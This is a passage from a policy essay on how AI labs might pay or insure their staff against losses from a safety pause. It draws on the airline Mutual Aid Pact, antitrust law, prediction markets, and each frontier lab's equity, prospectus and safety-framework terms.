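At first, members paid the struck airline only the net profit they made from passengers who had switched to them, and only if the strike was unlawful or broke with official procedures or recommendations. Members later widened the pact to cover most strikes and added payments of 25% of the struck airline's normal operating costs for the flights it had stopped. In 1969 they raised this to 50% for the early part of a strike. They also raised the limit on each member's contribution to these payments from 0.5% to 1% of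 its previous year's income, according to *Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact*, a 1975 law review article.

Some airlines then made money during strikes. National shut down completely for four months and still earned $810,000. Northwest ran 29% of its operations during a five-month strike and made $17.9 million before tax. These figures come from an official examiner, as quoted in a brief by the pilots' union, which opposed the pact. But Time also reported that the payments made Northwest profitable during a strike, and that strikes had shut it down about one day in ten since 1960.

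Other members bore the cost. United, the biggest contributor, had $17.5 million in working capital at the end of 1970 and estimated it would have had $47.2 million without the pact.

The payments seem to have let airlines hold out through longer strikes but left staff pay about the same. Unterberger and Koziara (1980), in *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance*, examined payments and strikes over the pact's whole life and concluded that it brought higher costs and benefits "and longer strikes, but little else". *Does strike insurance matter?* found no significant effect on the earnings of mechanics or flight attendants, and a barely significant 3% reduction for pilots.

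When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, an amendment sponsored by the pilots' union made continuing the pact impractical, according to ALPA's *Legislative and Political Report*. The conditions that survive in *49 USC 42111*, which now concerns international flights, allow payments of up to 60% of direct operating costs for at most eight weeks, and none for the first 30 days of a strike.

### A pool for AI labs

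Following the original pact, AI labs could agree that when one pauses, its rivals pay the profit they make from its customers into the pool, which would compensate the paused lab's staff. The rule is attractive because rivals would gain less from carrying on. But it would be hard to tell which customers had switched because of the pause, and there may be no profit to share. Gulf News reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, although it made $2.46 billion on an adjusted measure that excludes stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

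A levy on revenue would be simpler. If four rivals each had $60 billion in annual revenue and contributed 1%, the pool would have $2.4 billion. That is twice the loss for the example lab's evaluators, but only 13% of the loss for all its staff.

Northwest's record suggests that a lab that was behind, or whose next model was late anyway, could pause often and let its rivals pay to keep its staff. Paying staff directly, with none of the money going to the company, would reduce the incentive to do this. The finding about longer strikes is less worrying, because a longer pause could be a good result if financial pressure would otherwise have forced the lab to restart too early.

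An insurance pool among AI labs would be weakest in a joint pause, when few members would have income to pay the others. American railroads' strike insurance, supported by 189 companies, stopped all benefits if half the members faced strikes at once. With only about five frontier labs, an AI pool might reach that point once three paused.

#### What competition law might make of it

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a formal agreement to pause could fall into that group. A safety justification might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who claimed that price competition endangered the public. Even a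 lab that expected to win could face years of litigation and triple damages.

A compensation pool carries less antitrust risk, because each lab would still decide for itself whether to stop, and Felstead thinks purely voluntary pauses raise little concern. But the pool would reward a competitor for producing less. American Airlines and JetBlue had a similar term in their alliance, under which the airline that grew more in a year paid the one that grew less, according to Air Freight News. The US government and several states sued to stop the alliance, and in 2023 a federal judge ruled that it broke antitrust law. The alliance also involved sharing routes and revenue, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a pool would be illegal.

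The Mutual Aid Pact gives AI labs little legal reassurance either. Unions argued in court that it broke labour and antitrust law (Bazelon, *Air Line Pilots Association International*). The court upheld the pact in 1974 but refused to consider the antitrust claims because the unions hadn't first raised them with the airline regulator. That regulator's approval also shielded agreements from antitrust law, and AI labs have no equivalent protection.

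A pool could also create legal risk if it fixed what staff at different labs receive during a pause, because US authorities may treat agreements between employers to fix pay as crimes. Each lab could reduce this risk by setting its own staff's compensation and using the pool only to help fund it.

Regulators may soon give clearer guidance. In February 2026 the two federal antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, to replace the 2000 version they had withdrawn, according to the Mercatus Center. Anthropic has said that more clarity would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards, the International Center for Law & Economics notes. In March a White House official told antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official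 Says* (2026). His reason was that at least five frontier labs were competing hard, which doesn't support letting them pay each other to stop. Federal guidance also wouldn't bind state attorneys general.

It would be safer for each lab to sign a separate contract with an independent trust that sets its own terms. Felstead considers a similar structure for a coordinated pause, built around a shared auditor, more defensible than a direct agreement but still risky. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Congress could authorise a compensation pool in the same law.

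### Betting on a pause

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract on a pause costs 10 cents, the implied chance of a pause is about 10%. To offset the $3.6 million they would lose in a pause, the example employee would need to buy 4 million contracts for $400,000. If there was a pause, the contracts would pay $4 million, a net gain of $3.6 million. If there was no pause within the year, the employee would lose the $400,000.

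That is slightly cheaper than the insurance premium, but only if the employee can buy 4 million contracts at 10 cents. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its browser, a pattern that stood out as possible insider trading. One employee's $400,000 hedge would be bigger than those bets combined. If it pushed the average price up to 20 cents, the employee would need 4.5 million contracts, costing $900,000. The evaluators' colleagues would also be trying to buy, which could raise the price further.

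Even small trades can get people fired. OpenAI, whose policies forbid using its confidential information for personal gain, fired an employee who had used such information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast lost his job after Kalshi found that he had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success (Pollard 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*). Yet prediction market operators have sometimes courted insiders, arguing that their bets make prices more informative (Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*).

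Employers are starting to restrict such bets. One law firm advises companies to bar staff from betting on any outcome tied to their own employer, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. GoDaddy has said that its insider trading policy covers prediction markets. A lab could make an exception for staff who only want to offset a loss, but it would struggle to tell them apart from staff trading on inside information. Risk evaluators almost always know something about the chance of a pause that other traders don't.

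The bigger danger is that staff could profit from causing a pause. An evaluator who bought 8 million contracts at 10 cents would gain $7.2 million from a pause, twice what they would lose on their shares. The lab might never find out, because the evaluator could use an anonymous account or a friend's. A capped bonus avoids this problem because the lab decides how much it pays each person. Executives could also bet against a pause, which would give them another reason to avoid one.

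A trustee could buy contracts for the evaluators and limit each person's holding to their likely loss. But other traders would soon realise that the buyer represented people who could influence the outcome, and would raise their prices or stop trading, for the same reasons an insurer might refuse to sell cover.

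## Whether any lab has adopted such a design

No frontier lab has publicly adopted any of the four designs: cash pay for risk evaluators, guaranteed pay and vesting through a halt, a pause bonus, or insurance against a pause. Some labs have measures that would offset part of what staff would lose in a pause, but they adopted them mostly for other reasons.

| Lab | What staff hold | Closest public measure | What it lacks |
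|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Options and RSUs in a newly listed company | Early share sales on preset dates | Staff bear the whole fall on shares they haven't sold |
| OpenAI | Equity in a private company | No vesting cliff | Dismissed staff still lose everything unvested |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet shares | Paid notice periods for some UK staff | Covers people who resign, not people idled by a halt |
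| Meta | Meta shares | None, though staff can sell as shares vest | Any protection specific to a pause |
| xAI | Probably shares in its parent, SpaceX | No vesting cliff | The same as at OpenAI |

### Where a scheme would show up

A lab could have a scheme that nobody outside knows about, but only a fairly small one. Covering a 40% fall for Anthropic's non-founder staff would cost about $93 billion, and a listed company could hardly keep that promise out of its accounts. A promise written into the contracts of 50 risk evaluators could go unnoticed. OpenAI is still private and publishes less, but a promise to thousands of its staff would probably have leaked.

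Anyone checking a particular lab has five places to look:

- **Job advertisements.** An ad that offers a safety role equity rules out cash-only pay for that role.
- **The equity plan and standard award agreement.** These say what happens to vesting during leave or after dismissal. Listed companies usually file their plans as exhibits, which press coverage rarely reaches. Useful search terms are "leave of absence", "suspension" and "cause".
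- **The prospectus or annual report.** A large bonus promise or a reserve should appear among the company's commitments. The section on executive pay gives dismissal terms too, but only for the people at the top.
- **The safety framework.** It says when the company would stop, and occasionally how it would afford to.
- **Staff accounts.** One evaluator who admits to holding shares disproves a cash-only rule. No number of such accounts can prove that nobody has a private deal.

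Safety frameworks need the most careful checking because companies rewrite them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic later said that it had defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning-sign tests. The policy change was marked in a PDF linked from the version history page but not in the main version history itself, so the marked-up versions are the better source.

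### Anthropic's prospectus

The S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 is the best document to check. Press coverage of it discusses staff equity, selling rules and some 90 pages of risks, but mentions no payment, reserve or insurance policy tied to a pause, so Anthropic very probably has no company-wide pause bonus. The coverage is weaker evidence about vesting, because a clause on vesting during a pause would be in the equity plan, where few reporters would look.

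In its IPO filing, Anthropic comes close to saying that a pause would hurt its business. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report from a draft that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue. In the draft, Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It also says that the returns on safety spending are unclear, and that safety has to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The people who inform those calls hold shares whose value depends on the release going ahead.

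thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If that's right, the company has little reason to budget for a pause that only its own staff would pay for.

Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has tried to insure its staff against a pause. Its prospectus does mention insurance, but in connection with liability for harm. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that for a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity.

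#### Evaluators seem to get the same kind of pay as everyone else

According to Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*, pay is standard and non-negotiable across the company. An evaluator who wanted cash instead of shares would therefore probably have to persuade Anthropic to change its policy. Carlsmith and Thomas both hold Anthropic equity while working on safety or on the character of its models, so the company has no general rule against such staff holding equity. Standard pay would make that rule easier to introduce, because Anthropic wouldn't have to bargain with each person.

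Competition for staff makes it harder for a lab to stop offering evaluators shares. Anthropic says in its S-1 that competition for qualified employees has intensified significantly, especially around San Francisco, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero*.

#### Early share sales

If the example employee had Anthropic's selling rights and the share price held steady, selling 10% of their vested shares on the first day would cut the loss in a later pause from $3.6 million to $3.36 million. Selling the further 35% after the annual results would cut it to $2.52 million. This reduction would cost the company almost nothing.

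According to the schedule in Financial Express, former employees can sell in the same early windows. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's 2025 buyback also included people who had left. Someone who resigns over safety therefore doesn't lose the chance to sell by leaving.

But Anthropic didn't design these rules with a pause in mind. A first-day sale gives staff some money and new investors more shares to trade. According to Mint, the preset selling plans that follow are meant to reduce insider trading and let executives speak more freely to staff about sensitive matters. The plans happen to suit evaluators, who need to set their sales well before they see test results, but they give little protection once a pause begins. For example, a plan with a minimum price of $80 sells nothing if the shares drop to $50.

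Lock-up agreements also usually forbid hedging the locked shares, which would leave staff with no way to protect the rest.

Some staff may be increasing their exposure to a fall in the share price. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that employees may be able to borrow against their shares to buy property. Suppose the example employee borrowed $2 million against their vested shares, and a pause then cut the value of those shares from $6 million to $3.6 million. The lender might demand more security or early repayment when the employee could sell only part of their holding. A promise to cover the loss two years later wouldn't help the employee much in meeting that demand.

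### The policy that promised to prepare for a pause

Anthropic has come closer than any other lab to making a financial commitment. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay before releasing a model, if either proved necessary.

The promise was about keeping the company going. It did not specify a sum or an account, and it contained nothing about staff. Still, a lab that took it seriously would have had to ask how it would pay people during a halt and whether they would stay.

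The October 2024 rewrite seems to have dropped the reference to finances. It instead committed the lab to having internal procedures for incidents, including a pause in training, and to rehearsing them. It also committed the lab not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. This protects staff who speak up from one kind of threat, but not from a fall in the value of their shares.

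Version 3.0, of February 2026, went much further. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accused it of abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also argued more broadly that Anthropic has made many commercially costly choices for safety, including the delay to Mythos. Nothing in their exchange suggests that the financial promise to be able to afford a pause came back. It would mean less if it had, because the policy no longer commits the company to pause alone.

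Anthropic now has enough cash to pay every salary for years, which would make a pause easier. But it has also taken on some $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and it can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. A company managing its finances to support a pause would presumably have paid extra for the right to cancel.

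### Asking applicants about worthless stock

Anthropic asks job candidates about a safety decision that would make its stock worthless, Axios reported in August 2026. The question comes up in a "culture interview" that all candidates have with an employee from outside human resources, according to Xataka's *En las entrevistas de Anthropic preguntan qué harías*.

Accounts differ on how standard the question is. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s ‘Mission Vs Profit’ Test* says two former employees disputed that it is part of the process. Xataka, relaying the same Axios report, says they said only that Anthropic didn't use to ask it that way. Xataka's version fits better with the rest of the evidence, since posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, began to mention the question only in 2025, and people who left earlier wouldn't have encountered it. Another former employee said the questions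 are suggestions rather than a script, so some interviewers may never ask it.

One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they "would not be happy if the stock went to 0". They added that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business, and the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Most people would probably also be unhappy if their stock became worthless, but candidates who read that post will know to say something else. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, so many of them will arrive with a better answer prepared.

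An applicant also has no Anthropic shares yet. It is much easier to accept losing money you've never had than to accept losing it four years later, when your mortgage depends on it. A lab could check whether attitudes last by asking its staff the same question anonymously every year.

The question is useful as the kind of early warning Tyre recommends, since a candidate who has imagined the loss can't later claim to be surprised. It might also put off a few people who care only about money. Amodei also asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*), which has a similar purpose. Both practices may help select staff who would support a pause, but neither would reduce the example employee's $3.6 million loss.

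### Votes without a financial stake

Anthropic comes closest to the disinterested board described earlier. Its trust elects directors through Class T shares, which carry no right to the company's profits. If a pause made the company's shares worthless, the trust would lose nothing, and neither should its trustees. The trust gets more power once enough founders leave. Until then, in thezvi's reading, founders and employees can overrule it.

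The prospectus also describes Class E shares, which give employees votes on certain special matters but no economic rights. thezvi says Anthropic allots them almost entirely in proportion to the shares each person has pledged to charity, so an employee can give up the money and keep some influence. A lab designing a cash scheme could copy this arrangement so that cautious staff who sell their shares don't lose all their votes. But the votes currently don't cover ordinary decisions, and they disappear when the founders' special share does.

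The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal financial stake in a pause but still leaves them with a large one. On a holding of $20 billion, each would keep $4 billion, and a 40% fall in the share price would cost them $1.6 billion and their chosen causes $6.4 billion. Gulf News reports that they also can't sell most of their stock for 365 days after the listing, so that stock will be fully exposed to any fall in price during what could be a year of difficult decisions.

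OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of the commercial company. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, directors deciding a safety question must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is a stronger instruction than the one Anthropic's directors have, which includes shareholders' interests. A safety committee under the Foundation can also stop a release.

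But the Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI. It received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and that stake funds its charitable work. A 40% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it about $52 billion. Even directors who hold no shares themselves might hesitate before sharply cutting the budget for curing diseases. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its shares have no financial value to it.

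### OpenAI's job offers

OpenAI once did something very similar to paying researchers in assets that wouldn't lose value in a pause. Emails from the Musk case indicate that in early 2016 it offered new hires a bonus they could take in cash or in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. As a nonprofit, it had no shares of its own to give. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and began paying staff in stakes in that arm instead. SpaceX stock would be an odd choice today, because SpaceX owns xAI and its shares might rise if OpenAI paused.

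The clearest recent evidence is OpenAI's advertisement for a Head of Preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity. This person runs the framework OpenAI uses to decide whether a model's capabilities are too dangerous to release, so they would be near the top of any list of risk evaluators. Altman promoted the vacancy himself, so the equity wasn't an oversight in a minor posting. If the grant matched OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million, a 40% fall in its value would cost the holder $600,000 on a single year's grant, which is more than the salary. A grant for such a senior role is probably much bigger.

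OpenAI's ad shows that equity was then the default for a job in which it creates an obvious conflict of interest. The ad doesn't show that anyone there considered cash and rejected it, and a successful candidate could have negotiated different terms. Other labs may well offer evaluators the same mix.

OpenAI also shortened its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in 2025, and later that year told staff it would drop the cliff altogether. The Wall Street Journal reported that the aim was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. xAI had reportedly made a similar change a few months earlier, and both companies were competing hard for researchers.

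Removing the vesting cliff helps new evaluators. Suppose someone joins on the example employee's terms, with $3 million vesting evenly over three years, and the lab dismisses them after five months for objecting to a release. They would leave with no shares under a six-month cliff, but would keep about $417,000 worth if there were no cliff. They would still lose the other $2.6 million, and someone with three years' service gains nothing from the change.

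Anthropic seems to have kept a vesting cliff of about six months, at least until recently, judging by when Coxon's first equity was due to vest.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and Meta need such a scheme less, because a pause would cost their staff less. Neither has publicly promised staff anything if it pauses. Both have published frameworks that describe when a model would need stronger safeguards, and Meta said in its 2025 version that it would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical and couldn't reduce. Neither framework covers pay.

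DeepMind has reportedly paid some UK staff not to work for up to a year after they resign, under non-compete terms. The terms are meant to protect Google's lead, but they suggest that a large AI company will pay scarce researchers not to work for a year when it thinks the alternative is worse. Paying them through a pause would involve the same calculation. DeepMind couldn't hold staff in California to such terms.

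xAI is harder to assess. SpaceX listed in June 2026, so staff who hold its shares have an asset that also depends on rockets and satellite internet. Its prospectus spent about 38 pages on risk factors, compared with roughly 80 in the main body of Anthropic's draft, Wang and Soni found. Length isn't a measure of caution, but a reader looking for plans to handle a pause has less to go on. The listing reportedly created about 4,400 millionaires among 22,000 staff, or one in five, against 96% at Anthropic. Those figures cover the whole of SpaceX, and xAI's researchers may be much richer than its welders.

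### What happened to pay in 2026

No public account describes anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic losing salary or vesting, going on compulsory leave, or receiving compensation because of the 2026 halts. Pay most likely continued as usual. Most of the halts lasted only weeks, both companies kept selling their existing models, and putting hundreds of researchers on unpaid leave would have made the news. Anthropic also moved some engineers to safety and security work, though it didn't present this as a guarantee.

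That is mildly encouraging about short pauses, but it's weak evidence about a 12-month one, when revenue might fall and executives would have to decide how many idle researchers to keep. A habit of paying staff as normal also doesn't give them an enforceable right to that pay.

OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, within two weeks of the incident that prompted the September training halt. These are the only known dismissals from the period, and the case is ambiguous. If OpenAI had promised not to dismiss staff without good cause around the time of a pause, someone independent would have had to decide whether the alleged mishandling counted as good cause. No such promise is public, and neither is what happened to the three employees' unvested shares.
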